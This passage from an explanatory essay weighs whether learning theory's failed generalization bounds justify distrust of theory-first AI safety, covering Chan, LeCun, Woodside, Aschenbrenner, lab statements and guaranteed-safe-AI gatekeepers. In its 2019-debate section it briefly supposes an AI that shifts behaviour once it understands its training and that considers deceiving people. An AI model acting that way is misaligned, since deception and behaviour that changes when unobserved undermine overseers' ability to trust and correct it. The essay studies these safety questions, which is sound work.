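4. Theorists can separate the effects of different settings, as they did with μP.
5. Different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

One of the simple laws concerns the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends as the weights change. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature s, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If s is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that used the whole data set for each step, the curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists later explained that the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, and their equations closely match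 the path of the weights in real networks.

Learning mechanics is theory-first but not proof-based, in the terms used here, and Simon and colleagues do not promise guarantees. The research they describe favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds", and mostly concerns totals and averages rather than individual weights or answers. They admit that theory still "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They hope it will eventually support AI safety, partly by giving regulators a clear description of what they are regulating and partly by helping mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs.

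### Chan's review and second thoughts

In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan was not convinced that the theory would be broad or useful, though the paper made a better case that some theory would exist. Chan thought most of the work so far had explained facts that experimenters already knew, and that engineers could have found the notable exception, μP, by experiment or with a simple toy model. Chan also objected that learning mechanics offered "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", so it could not be used to audit one.

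The point about toy models is partly right, since the calculation above with input and output weights takes only a few lines. But engineers had been guessing large models' settings from small ones for years, with unreliable results, before they learned from the theory which quantities to hold constant. Chan added that engineers had not found academic theories of this kind useful for large language models. If Chan meant to include μP, Cohere's account contradicts the claim.

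Three days later, after talking to colleagues and rereading older papers, Chan partly withdrew the criticism. Greg Yang had built μP on earlier Google Brain research into how signals pass through networks with random weights, though Chan had credited it to Yang's brilliance alone. At least one tradition in deep-learning theory had therefore made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. Chan now planned to recommend this tradition first to mathematically minded newcomers.

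Chan did not retract everything and still calls the random-label experiments and Nagarajan and Kolter's result "genuinely damning" for the older approaches to generalization. Chan also notes in the post that the work on infinite width addresses different questions, and that nobody has yet established a theory that explains why overparameterized networks generalize or which features they learn.

A reader commented that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, because it only keeps the signals inside a network at a stable size. Chan agreed that μP "by itself is not relevant to safety", and had mentioned it only as evidence against dismissing theory for having no successes. That is a reasonable use of μP, but while it can help a company train a model efficiently, it doesn't show whether the model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon.

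## Who turned this record into a reason to distrust theory-first AI safety?

The failure of generalization theory is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it turned people against theory-first safety research. A few researchers have written some version of the argument that this failure is a reason to distrust such research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on experiments in their safety work, but none of them cites the failure of generalization bounds as a reason.

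### Alchemy and steam engines

The best-known argument about the place of theory in deep learning began in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received the Test of Time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Their winning paper was about kernel machines, an older and better understood kind of model. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made useful discoveries without understanding them, and Rahimi thought researchers were now collecting tricks in much the same way. A dispute followed between Rahimi, who worked at Google, and Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks (Synced, 2017).

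In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that theorists naturally prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes important in practice.

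LeCun also thought that insisting on theory had already done harm. Nobody could guarantee that training a neural network would find good weights, although it usually did. Most of the field therefore neglected neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods that had such guarantees. LeCun compared this to searching for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

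This exchange is only weak evidence of distrust in theory-first safety. LeCun's reply is about inventing useful methods and does not mention safety. He also calls understanding a good thing and urges Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning instead of complaining about its absence. LeCun blamed guarantees about optimization (whether training finds good weights), not generalization, for misleading the field. Recht, who co-wrote the speech, was also one of the five researchers behind *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, so at least one person who had helped expose the failure of the old theory took it as a reason to want a better one.

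The history of the steam engine can also support the opposite conclusion about safety. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland pointed out that engineers needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters. LeCun's examples show that people can build a machine before they understand it, but not that they can make it safe without that understanding.

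### Advice to safety researchers

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied a similar argument to safety in 2022, in an introduction to machine learning for people who want to reduce AI risks. In a section on the limits of theory, they warned that researchers in new fields are often tempted to turn their problems into mathematics, even when the problems are unsuited to it. Their main example was computer vision, which researchers in the 1980s treated largely as applied mathematics. Years of work by very able people did not solve it, and the major advances came later, from large image datasets and deep learning.

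Hendrycks and Woodside described deep learning as mostly engineering. They observed that new papers claim every year to explain why neural networks generalize, but the question remains unsettled. Even the experimental findings that a theory would have to explain often fail to last. For example, one way of measuring errors in predicted pixel values used to work noticeably better than another, but no longer did. They concluded that such an unpredictable field is poorly suited to work done at a whiteboard, and that much research has to proceed by trial and error. They were writing about how to make AI safer, so their advice applied to safety research too.

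The passage connects generalization theory only loosely with distrust of theory-first safety. Generalization gets one sentence, alongside the history of computer vision and the fragility of experimental findings. The complaint in that sentence, that nobody had settled on an explanation, is milder than the discovery that whole families of bounds could not work. Hendrycks and Woodside also reported that even doctoral students in the field admitted that theory had not yet produced insights practitioners could use. That was too pessimistic, since Yang and colleagues published their work on μP in the same year. Woodside and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner have each argued more explicitly that theory's poor record in building AI is a reason to doubt its prospects for making AI safe.

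Hoogland (2023) used the failed bounds much more directly in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, a post for researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals people intend. The post describes learning theorists as competing to produce "vacuous bounds" and rejects uniform convergence as the wrong approach. Hoogland said that one aim of the post was to stop other alignment researchers from "wasting their time" on such theory.

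However, Hoogland wanted them to use a different theory, singular learning theory. Hoogland thought a mathematical theory of learning could help alignment researchers design better experiments and develop tools for examining networks. One reader replied that singular learning theory had not yet predicted anything substantial about real networks, and that even the neural tangent kernel, which Hoogland dismissed, had done better. The record of generalization theory gave Hoogland a reason to distrust one branch of mathematics, but not theory-first safety in general.

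### Chan's account of a field that gave up

Chan has made the broadest claim about opinion among safety researchers. In *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, Chan writes that independent safety groups gave up on a theory of deep learning long ago, except for "maybe 3-4 research groups". Chan says that the people who build AI systems and most academic researchers, including some former theorists, are pessimistic too.

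In another post from April 2026, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan writes that the random-label experiments "shattered the feeling of optimism" among theorists. Chan admits that the title exaggerates and that the field was not especially healthy beforehand. In a reply to a reader of the review, Chan points to the same result and says that people began to abandon deep-learning theory between 2016 and 2018.

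Chan has read the theory closely, so Chan's testimony deserves some weight. But Chan did not survey the independent groups or report the reasons they gave. The timing is consistent with the random-label experiments being the cause, but deep learning was also advancing quickly in those years with little help from theory. A researcher could also give up on a theory of deep learning without giving up on theory-first safety, because a proof about what a system does may not require an explanation of how it learned.

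Chan does see value in some mathematical work. In the reply, Chan gives more credit to simple models of superposition than to all of deep-learning theory. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units. These models led to sparse autoencoders, and Chan reports that at least one leading laboratory uses versions of them in production.

### What the laboratories say

Anthropic has come closest to citing theory's record. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that science and engineering rarely advance quickly without close contact with the thing being studied. It adds that there are too many possible AI systems, ways for them to fail and ways to prevent failure for researchers to explore "from the armchair alone". Researchers who tried might spend years on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

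A footnote gives an example of each mistake. Researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that local minima might stop neural networks from learning. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a much better setting may exist elsewhere. Adversarial examples took researchers by surprise. These are inputs, such as photographs, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer with confidence.

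The first example is about optimization, as LeCun's was. The second is about generalization, but it concerns a weakness that theorists did not foresee rather than the success that their bounds failed to explain. Anthropic therefore uses theory's record to support experimental safety research, but does not rely on the vacuous bounds. It still expects good experiments to make better theoretical work possible, and hopes that mechanistic interpretability might eventually provide strong guarantees of safety.

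OpenAI gives a different reason. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it describes its method as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use each one. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects gradual improvements, so that developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

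OpenAI mentions formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its requirements. It describes this as impractical for people to do on a large scale, but suggests that future AI systems might help. It does not mention learning theory. In a later statement of its principles, OpenAI reaffirmed iterative deployment but said this was not its only safety strategy.

Google DeepMind's main reason for not taking a theory-first approach is lack of time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some approaches could offer stronger and more general theoretical guarantees, but write that "it is unclear that they will be ready in time". They consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, so they concentrate on safety measures that developers could quickly add to existing training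 methods. They also expect no large jumps in ability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, which would let developers test these measures on each new generation of systems. They do not cite the random-label paper.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), a newer essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, pays more attention to the shortcomings of theory. Nguyen writes that existing theory often cannot specify in advance when a network will generalize or remain reliable, so developers rely on testing and monitoring in place of understanding. Nguyen sees this as a gap that researchers should try to close, and credits generalization bounds, though loose, with helping to explain why more training data improves performance. Nguyen is more sceptical about formal verification, which is hard to apply to modern networks or limited to tasks where people can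 define a correct result precisely. The essay is one employee's analysis, not a statement of company policy.

### Scaling and short timelines

The success of scaling explains much of this preference for experiments. Anthropic says that several of its founders worked on scaling laws in 2019, and that the results helped justify training GPT-3, an early large language model. The laws also convinced many of them that AI would advance very quickly. According to Nguyen, scaling also made theory seem less necessary. Researchers once needed considerable understanding to design the better algorithms that improved performance. Once more data and computing power reliably produced better models, companies could make progress without explaining it.

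Scaling also makes experiments more attractive for safety research. If future systems are larger versions of present ones, tests on present systems should reveal something about future ones. Anthropic adds that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Researchers who want to study these methods and dangers need access to large models more than they need a theory.

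Short timelines are the best-documented reason for distrusting theory-first safety, because Shah and colleagues explicitly weigh theoretical guarantees against the time available. A researcher could accept their argument without knowing anything about vacuous bounds, since even a promising theory is of little use if it arrives too late. But the record of theory may still have had an indirect influence, because any estimate of when guarantees will be ready depends partly on how fast theorists have progressed, and they worked for decades on bounds that remained vacuous for large networks. Shah and colleagues do not say whether this affected their judgement.

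### Commercial pressure

Companies have little reason to admit to commercial pressure, so its absence from their statements does not show that they felt none. In his notes on Anthropic's essay, Andy Matuschak criticizes the company for never discussing the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain from moving faster. Fortune (2025) reported a similar complaint about OpenAI from Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research. He accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history and argued that its statement on safety subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

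The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for theoretical work on alignment, published another criticism, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It presents its author's views, not necessarily the institute's. The author compares OpenAI's emphasis on uncertainty with old advertisements in which tobacco and oil companies used gaps in scientific knowledge to play down the harm their products might cause. The author also rejects the idea that people can learn about dangerous AI only by building it, arguing that researchers can test a theory against existing evidence and should not run an experiment they think might kill everyone.

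These criticisms show that learning from released products suits the companies' interests, but not that profit led them to prefer experiments to theory. A company can also experiment on a model without selling it, as Anthropic did with the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and at first used for safety research instead of releasing. Commercial pressure is an even weaker explanation for the independent safety groups that Chan describes, since they have no large AI models to sell.

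### Earlier theoretical work on alignment

Disappointment with earlier alignment theory may be another cause, but the companies' explanations of their methods contain little evidence for it. The closest example is that Shah and colleagues set aside a risk that comes from theoretical models of intelligence. These models usually describe an agent that learns very efficiently while in use. Such an agent might revise its basic concepts so thoroughly that its goals also changed, which would undo its safety training.

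Shah and colleagues judged in 2025 that language models were far from learning this powerfully while in use, so their approach does not directly address the risk. They recommend watching for signs that models are getting closer. They think the theory describes a different kind of system from the ones companies were building, which is not the same as saying that alignment theorists had failed.

### Boaz Barak's reasons

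Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, knew the problems of generalization theory firsthand. He co-wrote the 2020 article with Bansal and Kaplun on what the random-label experiments meant, and later joined OpenAI and worked on safety. If the failed bounds had driven theorists towards experimental safety research, Barak might be expected to say so.

Barak's early comments were fairly sympathetic to theory. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Barak agreed with LeCun that a lack of theory should not hold back useful methods, but defended starting with simple cases when the aim is understanding, because researchers can extend what they learn from them. Barak was more doubtful in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, which compares deep learning to teaching a student a skill instead of fitting a statistical model. Barak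 strongly suspects in that piece that no full theory of deep learning exists.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argues for experimental work on other grounds. Barak expected AI to reach roughly the level of AGI within two to four years, largely through bigger versions of existing models, and therefore doubted that safety methods would work on future systems if they showed no signs of working on current ones. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its passenger death rate about a hundredfold, and Barak writes of AI that "We don't have 50 years".

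Barak also disagrees with the common argument that people must understand a system to make it safe. People already manage companies and complex software without completely understanding them, by requiring them to meet specifications, regulations and contracts. Barak wants AI systems to follow their specifications as reliably as the task demands, even when an adversary supplies some of their input, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to achieve this.

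## Does theory's poor record in building AI predict a poor record in making it safe?

Barak's argument from short timelines would hold even if learning theory had a better record, but Thomas Woodside argued from the record itself. In 2022 a reader, Morgan Rogers, asked how *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, the introduction Woodside had written with Hendrycks, could help safety researchers, since much of it describes how people make AI more capable. Woodside replied, in a comment that Hendrycks did not review, that the methods that have made AI capable are a guide to those that could make it safe.

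### Woodside's inference

The argument has five steps:

1. Making AI more capable and making it safe are both ways of shaping machine learning systems.
2. There is far more research on capability than on safety, so capability research is the best evidence of which methods can shape such systems.
3. In capability research, mathematical proofs have largely not worked.
4. Deep learning is therefore probably not amenable to proofs.
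5. Usable theory for safety is therefore unlikely too.

Recommending engineering over theory also assumes that trial and error can make AI safe enough. Woodside believes it can, but grants that it leaves more room for mistakes and that theory would be "a lot more ironclad" if anyone could produce it. Woodside thinks people who believe trial and error will never ensure safety should work on theory, even though they should expect it to fail too.

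The exception shows how much the argument depends on comparing theory with engineering. If theory has a 5% chance of making AI safe and engineering has a 60% chance, engineering is the better bet, but if engineering has no chance, theory is the best option available even at 5%. Theory's record is evidence only about theory's chance of success.

The conclusion is also too broad, because it covers usable theory of any kind, while Woodside's evidence concerns theory "in 'math proofs' sense of the word". Generalization bounds fit that evidence well, but μP is a counterexample to the conclusion. It is a usable theory of deep learning that engineers trust because of its results in tests rather than because of a proof.

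It can also be hard to tell what theory has contributed. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, an essay by a researcher at the AI safety organization PIBBSS, asks which parts of a mobile phone would exist without the theory of relativity. Rogers claimed that theory drives choices about network design and training efficiency. That may be true of some choices, but Rogers gave no examples, and such a general claim does little to weaken Woodside's third step.

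### Provable designs that cost capability

Rogers mainly objected that Woodside had misread the history. Theoretical approaches dominated machine learning for decades, and they lost because automated learning gave better results. In Rogers's view, this means that theory can shape learning systems, but that those systems are less capable. Safety may be worth that loss of capability. Developers already accept a similar loss when they obey privacy rules, since their systems could otherwise learn from much more data.

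The history partly supports Rogers, because some of the methods that LeCun thought had held neural networks back, such as support vector machines, came with guarantees and worked well. But Woodside's fourth step is about deep learning, which is what companies are building. Rogers's objection is a reason to build something else, or to accept a weaker network that is easier to analyse, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove useful things about deep networks.

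The "student" models of Zhu and colleagues, for example, gave up a little performance for a provable bound. Many users could accept that loss, but a guarantee against dangerous behaviour might require a far larger one than a guarantee about average accuracy.

Competition could make even a small loss hard to accept. A commenter called Quinn raised this objection to *a brief case for theorems*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Cinera, by comparing two blockchains (shared ledgers that can run financial programs). Ethereum developed quickly, with little theory, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hacks and other security failures. A group that split from its team started Cardano, which puts much more weight on formal verification. If provable security were a decisive advantage, Cardano should have overtaken Ethereum, but it had not. Quinn admitted that Ethereum might have won simply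 by being first. Still, the example suggests that buyers may not reward a provable design even where insecurity directly costs them money. Rogers's proposal might therefore need regulation, or an agreement among developers, to survive in the market.

Rogers also denied that theory has been useless for safety. According to Rogers, theoretical arguments identified some failures before real systems showed them, and researchers regularly work out attacks on image classifiers in theory first. Anthropic pointed out that theorists did not foresee adversarial examples, which came as a surprise. But predicting a failure is useful even without a proof that the system is otherwise safe. Woodside's argument does not account for this use of theory, because correctly predicting a failure does not make a system more capable and so would hardly appear in the record of capability research.

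Finally, Rogers pointed out that plenty of people were already doing trial-and-error engineering. Even if engineering deserves most of the effort, the next researcher might add more by working on theory. Woodside's inference compares the two approaches overall, so it doesn't show where one more researcher would add the most.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in a 2023 post, where he complained that far too few people were working on alignment. He put their number at about 300, compared with 100,000 or more machine learning researchers, and described many of the 300 as theorists with little connection to real models.

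Aschenbrenner criticized, among others, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, who had earlier led OpenAI's alignment team. Christiano was working on heuristic arguments, which are meant to support conclusions about a network when a full proof isn't feasible. Aschenbrenner called this an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". Aschenbrenner argued that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expected progress in alignment to come the same way.

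This version relies on a base rate and does not need Woodside's claim that deep learning resists proofs. Its weakness is that Aschenbrenner did not apply the same standard to alignment as a whole. Aschenbrenner treats the lack of progress on alignment as almost no evidence that the problem is intractable, because the effort so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4. By that standard, the lack of results from a few mathematicians working on safety is not much evidence either. The longer record of learning theory is better evidence, since many more people worked on it over several decades. But most of them were trying to explain generalization, so their failure is evidence about safety only if safety theorists face the same obstacles.

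A base rate also depends on the choice of comparison. Quinn listed practices that came before their theories: central banking by centuries, gambling by millennia, and breaking the Enigma code by less than a decade. Computing is an exception, because Gödel, Church and Turing worked out its theory before engineers built modern processors. Another commenter on Cinera's essay could not think of any area of security where proving theorems was very helpful. Others named cryptography and secure computer systems, and one added planes and trains, though only based on what engineers in the field had said. Even so, one of the people who replied said that proofs in deep learning had "by and large been a failure".

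In the successful cases, people wrote the algorithm or software themselves and knew what each part was for, whereas training produces a neural network's weights. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that proofs have done badly at analysing trained systems, which is narrower than Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

Aschenbrenner objects mainly to theory that is never tested by experiment. He still wants researchers to think ahead, and recommends looking for methods that might work on systems smarter than people, then testing them on current models. He calls the laboratories' plan of improvising with each new system "underwhelmingly unambitious" and says it should be a backup.

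### One success against every failure

One writer replying to Aschenbrenner argued that capability and safety are different kinds of problem, because improving a system requires only one method that works, while making it safe requires finding every way it could go seriously wrong. The writer admitted that they might be reasoning backwards from an existing belief.

Hit-and-miss methods can be enough to improve a model but not to catch all its serious faults. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 ideas for improving a model, each with an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Now suppose a system has 100 possible serious faults and the laboratory has an independent 95% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching them all is 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

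The reply gave further reasons why trial and error suits capability research better than alignment research. Capability researchers get quick feedback, can recover when something breaks, and have succeeded if their system scores well. Alignment researchers cannot test their methods on systems that nobody has built, may not survive the failure of a powerful enough system, and have no score that guarantees alignment.

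This weakens Woodside's first two steps, because a method's success at improving AI is poor evidence that it can rule out every disaster. But it does not make theory more likely to succeed, since a proof also has to cover every serious failure and will miss any that its definition of safety leaves out. The asymmetry makes safety harder for both approaches, and it makes theory the better choice only if it hurts engineering much more.

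How much engineering suffers depends on whether developers can learn from their mistakes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to safety, expected development to be gradual enough for people to correct AI systems as they fail. Partly for this reason, he roughly guessed a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. In the calculation above, the 100 would then exclude faults that show up early and do limited damage, leaving only those that stay hidden until they are catastrophic.

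The number of attempts humanity gets also depends partly on its choices. One commenter told Cinera that anyone who thinks humanity has only one shot should "figure out how to get more shots". Cinera expected gradual progress too, but thought theory was especially valuable in case humanity gets only a few shots.

### The 2019 debate on proof-level guarantees

The same disagreement had come up in a 2019 forum discussion, recommended in MIRI's newsletter, about whether powerful AI needs "proof-level guarantees". The person who started the discussion was unsure about the moral claim that it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without a guarantee close to a proof, but rejected the prediction that doing so would almost inevitably end in catastrophe.

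One participant doubted that anyone could prove an AI beneficial, but thought that testing was very likely to fail because an AI's behaviour might change abruptly as it approached human-level intelligence and came to understand its own training. The participant considered learning theory, which proves properties of algorithms, "far more applicable to questions of safety" than the experimental tradition in machine learning. Proofs could establish supporting claims, such as limits on certain kinds of error.

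The failure of generalization theory counts most directly against the hope of proving a limit on a learned system's errors. Such a limit is called a generalization bound. It has the right form for a safety guarantee, but in 2019 these bounds were vacuous for most large networks. Even a tight bound would not have addressed the participant's worry about a system that behaves differently in new circumstances, because it would not have covered distribution shift.

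Another participant accepted the prediction of near-certain catastrophe but valued proofs mainly as evidence of understanding, and doubted that the proofs themselves would do much to prevent it. People who could not prove anything about a system probably did not understand it well enough to know whether it was safe. The participant gave the example of a sorting program. A list of ten items has 3,628,800 possible orders, but nobody has to test them all. A list is in order if each item is no larger than the next, which takes nine comparisons to check, and the insight behind a good sorting method is often the same one that proves it correct. An AI built on a similar insight into alignment would pass a check for deception because of its design.

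The questioner replied that deception is not like sorting, because notions such as "deception", "aligned" and "want" have clear extremes but no exact definition that would settle every case. A tester only needs to recognize the clear cases, but a proof has to cover every possible situation. A tester may be able to tell from a conversation whether Bob is manipulating Alice, but proving that Bob will never manipulate anyone seems hopeless.

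The record of learning theory makes this objection stronger. In image classification, an error is simply a label that differs from the correct one. Theorists had that definition from the beginning and still could not prove useful limits on the error of large networks. Anyone who wants to prove that a network will not deceive people must first define deception. Another participant noted that the search for a definition would itself be informal and error-prone, and that people could trust the result only if many competent reviewers looked for flaws and found none. Those reviewers could look for flaws in the AI's design instead. The definition would be shorter than the design and easier to check, but proving that an AI satisfies it might take a lot of work and might restrict the design so much that the AI could not compete.

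The questioner also cited wind tunnels and crash tests as evidence that engineers get most of their confidence from testing. The participant with the sorting example answered that engineers start by understanding the system and use tests to catch mistakes. This participant added that engineers often make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which number to double to make an AI safer. This is a good reply, because engineers can learn about other crashes from a crash test largely because they understand how metal bends. But it supports theory-first research in general more than proof-based programs, since engineers can understand a beam without a formal proof that it will hold.

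The questioner also thought that testing could go beyond watching what an AI does in a laboratory. With better tools for examining networks, researchers could see whether an AI considers deceiving people when it has the opportunity. Those tools did not exist at the time, so both sides were counting on an understanding of AI that nobody yet had.

### The bridge and the resonance

In a separate exchange, a sceptic of theoretical guarantees used the example of a bridge to show how a proof can mislead. A designer assumes that the force on a bridge will never exceed some value K and proves that the bridge will stand. The bridge then collapses because of resonance, in which small pushes in time with its own movement build up into a large swing. The sceptic argued that assumptions that hold are very hard to find in a complicated environment.

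A defender of theory replied that a proof covering every force below K would also cover resonance, unless it assumed that the forces were steady. Resonance follows from the equations for anything that swings, so the proof would cover it even if the designer had never seen or thought of it.

The textbook formula for a simple oscillator shows what is at stake. A steady force F moves a structure of stiffness k by F/k. The same force applied in rhythm can eventually move it by

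F / (2ζk)

where ζ measures how quickly the swinging dies away. If ζ is 0.01, a force that would push the bridge deck 1 centimetre to the side can make it swing 50 centimetres each way. A designer who allows for changing forces gets this factor of 50 from the mathematics and builds a stronger bridge. A designer who assumes steady forces gets a valid proof about a bridge that may fall down.

The defender is right that theory can reveal dangers nobody has thought of, and that anyone writing a proof has to state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. The sceptic answered that a designer who had never seen a bridge fall this way would not know which assumption to challenge. Some bridges really were unsafe, so nobody could have proved them safe from true assumptions. The sceptic thinks that people who study complex real environments usually have to either prove nothing or rely on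 unrealistic assumptions.

Learning theory's classical bounds rest on too few assumptions about the data to be informative for large networks, and the one assumption they do rest on fails under distribution shift. A theorist can make a bound more informative by assuming more, but each added assumption might be false.

The defender still expected simple assumptions to be enough, because much the same learning methods work on images, sound, language, games and proteins, and whatever these have in common should be fairly simple. The sceptic guessed that any general theorem about what networks can learn would either require an impossible number of examples or assume conditions that most real tasks do not meet. Compression bounds have since given the defender some support, as the same assumption favouring networks that compress to short files gives non-vacuous bounds for both images and text.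 But these bounds certify a network after training has succeeded, while the two were arguing about theorems that would show in advance that training will succeed.

Cinera's essay led to a similar discussion, in which Cinera said the kind of theorem that would help is one proving that a system is safe if X is true. Such a theorem is valuable if people are much more confident of X than they were that the system is safe. Someone who is 60% sure that a system is safe and 99% sure of X should be at least 99% sure of its safety after seeing the proof. If they are only 50% sure of X, the theorem adds little to their confidence.

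One commenter imagined a disaster caused by misplaced confidence in X. A team proves that its training method produces a safe AI, using equations in which the weights change smoothly. Real training moves in steps, and at a critical point one step takes the network in a different direction from the one the equations predict. The scenario is hypothetical, but steps of ordinary size do overshoot in ways that smooth equations leave out. Cinera's answer was to start with simple theorems that assume little, and to test the work by experiment at every stage before building on it.

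### What the record supports

Theory's poor record could mean that theory will never explain trained networks, that it will not explain them in time, or that it cannot help with safety. Woodside's fourth step is closest to the first of these claims. The failed bounds are strong evidence against explanations that must hold for all data or that rely on uniform convergence alone. They are weaker evidence that theory will never explain trained networks, because compressibility accounts for part of why networks generalize and theorists can predict some features of training quite accurately.

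The claim about timing has better support. The sceptic in the bridge exchange illustrated it with two machines that check whether 21 coin tosses produced more heads or tails. One is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each toss. The other never makes a mistake but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. The error-prone machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Someone who tries to build the perfect machine, and has to guess if it isn't ready, is right 75% of the time.

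Decades of vacuous bounds are a reason to put the chance of finishing the perfect machine below 50%. They are not evidence about the other machine's error rate, and that machine would lose its advantage if it misreported about 15% of the tosses. Its mistakes in this example are independent and mostly harmless, whereas people who want proofs fear a single catastrophic mistake. Theory may also advance faster than it has in the past if AI systems take over some of the work, as OpenAI has suggested they might for formal verification.

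The record does not show that theory is useless, and Woodside did not claim that it is. Theorists can identify dangers, suggest experiments and prove limited results without explaining deep learning as a whole. The PIBBSS researcher complains that funders distribute millions of dollars on the basis of slogans little better than "theory good" or "theory bad". Some of the theoretical projects the researcher has looked at are empty, and some good ones continue long after they have stopped producing useful ideas. But people who have learned to distrust theory also dismiss modest improvements to known techniques as too theoretical. The record is a good reason to ask theorists for early results that others can test. Doing so could also exclude valuable work because, as the researcher points out, some of the greatest scientific breakthroughs came from people who pursued ideas they found elegant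 long before anyone else could use them.

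## Do proof-based safety programs depend on the theory that failed?

Theorists wanted generalization bounds to prove that a trained network would do well on new data. The failure of those bounds counts against a safety program only as far as the program depends on such a proof. The best-known proof-based program doesn't need one for the AI it is supposed to control, because it checks what the AI proposes to do, not how the AI works. But if the program's model of the world is a neural network, that model has to be accurate in new situations. The table compares generalization bounds with four lines of safety research.

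| | What the result is about | What it assumes | Does it need a trained network to generalize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization bound | A trained network's average error on new data | New data come from the same source as the training data | This is what it tries to prove |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Whether an AI's actions meet a safety specification | A mathematical model of the world is accurate wherever the AI acts | Not the AI itself, but any network that serves as the model of the world |
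| Bayesian harm bounds | The probability that an action does harm | The true theory of the world is among the candidates | Not in the theorems, but in practice a network would estimate the probabilities |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | The losses of an idealized learning agent | Some hypothesis is right about part of the world | The theorems are not about trained networks |
| Heuristic explanations | How often a particular network produces a certain kind of output | Someone can find an explanation of the network | No, the aim is to predict where it will fail |

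### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI" because they share three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a proved limit on the probability that it does not.

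They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three levels from each scale.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: people judge the system by intuition | 4: a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognize some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
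| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least level 8, which can calculate how much remains unchecked after a finite search. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

The top level for world models resembles the classical bounds, which had to hold for every distribution of data. A guarantee this general is possible for a property like "this program sorts any list correctly", which doesn't depend on the state of the world. Whether a drug will harm a patient depends on the patient's body, so a useful guarantee about the drug has to assume something about bodies.

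The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose doesn't depend on how the AI was built or on anyone understanding its inner workings. They mention theories of how networks generalize, including singular learning theory, but only as a possible way to draw stronger conclusions from tests. They note that learning theory also seeks formal guarantees, usually about narrow measures of performance.

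### How a gatekeeper works

Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's core authors, explained the approach in reply to a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He largely agreed with the objection that nobody can verify the weights of a complex neural network. Researchers can prove limits on the behaviour of simpler networks, but he thought this unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

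He proposed putting a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The AI can do any computation, but it has to submit its solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. Checking the proof is simple and takes little compute, and the gatekeeper lets the solution take effect only if the proof is valid.

For example, suppose a neural network controls the valve that fills a water tank. The tank contains 40 litres, and the specification requires the level to stay between 10 and 90 litres. According to the world model, the level rises by 9 to 11 litres a minute when the valve is open and falls by 4 to 6 litres a minute when it is closed.

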